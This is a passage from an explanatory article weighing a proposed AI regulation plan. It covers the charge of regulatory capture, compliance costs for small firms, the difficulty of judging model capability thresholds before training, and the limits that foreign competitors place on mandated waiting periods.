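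David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control, often by keeping out competitors. The worry is reasonable, because the cost of complying is usually a heavier burden for a smaller company, as it was in the seed industry. If assessments and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a company with $600 million would spend 3.3%.

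Some details of the plan count against the charge. Laws like California's already exempt companies with lower revenue from most requirements, and a federal law could do the same. The waiting period would most affect whichever company had the strongest model, and Amodei's company is among the most likely to have it. A rule also isn't necessarily bad because a company benefits from it. Federal inspection in 1906 benefited large meat packers by reassuring foreign buyers, but it also made meat safer.

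A harder problem is whether officials could use the power well. NIH's committee could ask for a survival test on an existing strain, but an official deciding whether to block a training run would have to predict the abilities of a model that did not exist yet. Anthropic has found it difficult to say how far even its existing models are from a threshold. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. Evaluators inside the company would help, since they could watch the model's abilities grow during training and recommend stopping partway through.

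Foreign competitors also limit the plan. A wait of 60 to 90 days is about as long as the lead Raschka measured for the best closed models over the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Companies could still sell their models during the wait, so they would not lose the whole lead. But a government that imposed long or repeated delays would soon need other countries to do the same.
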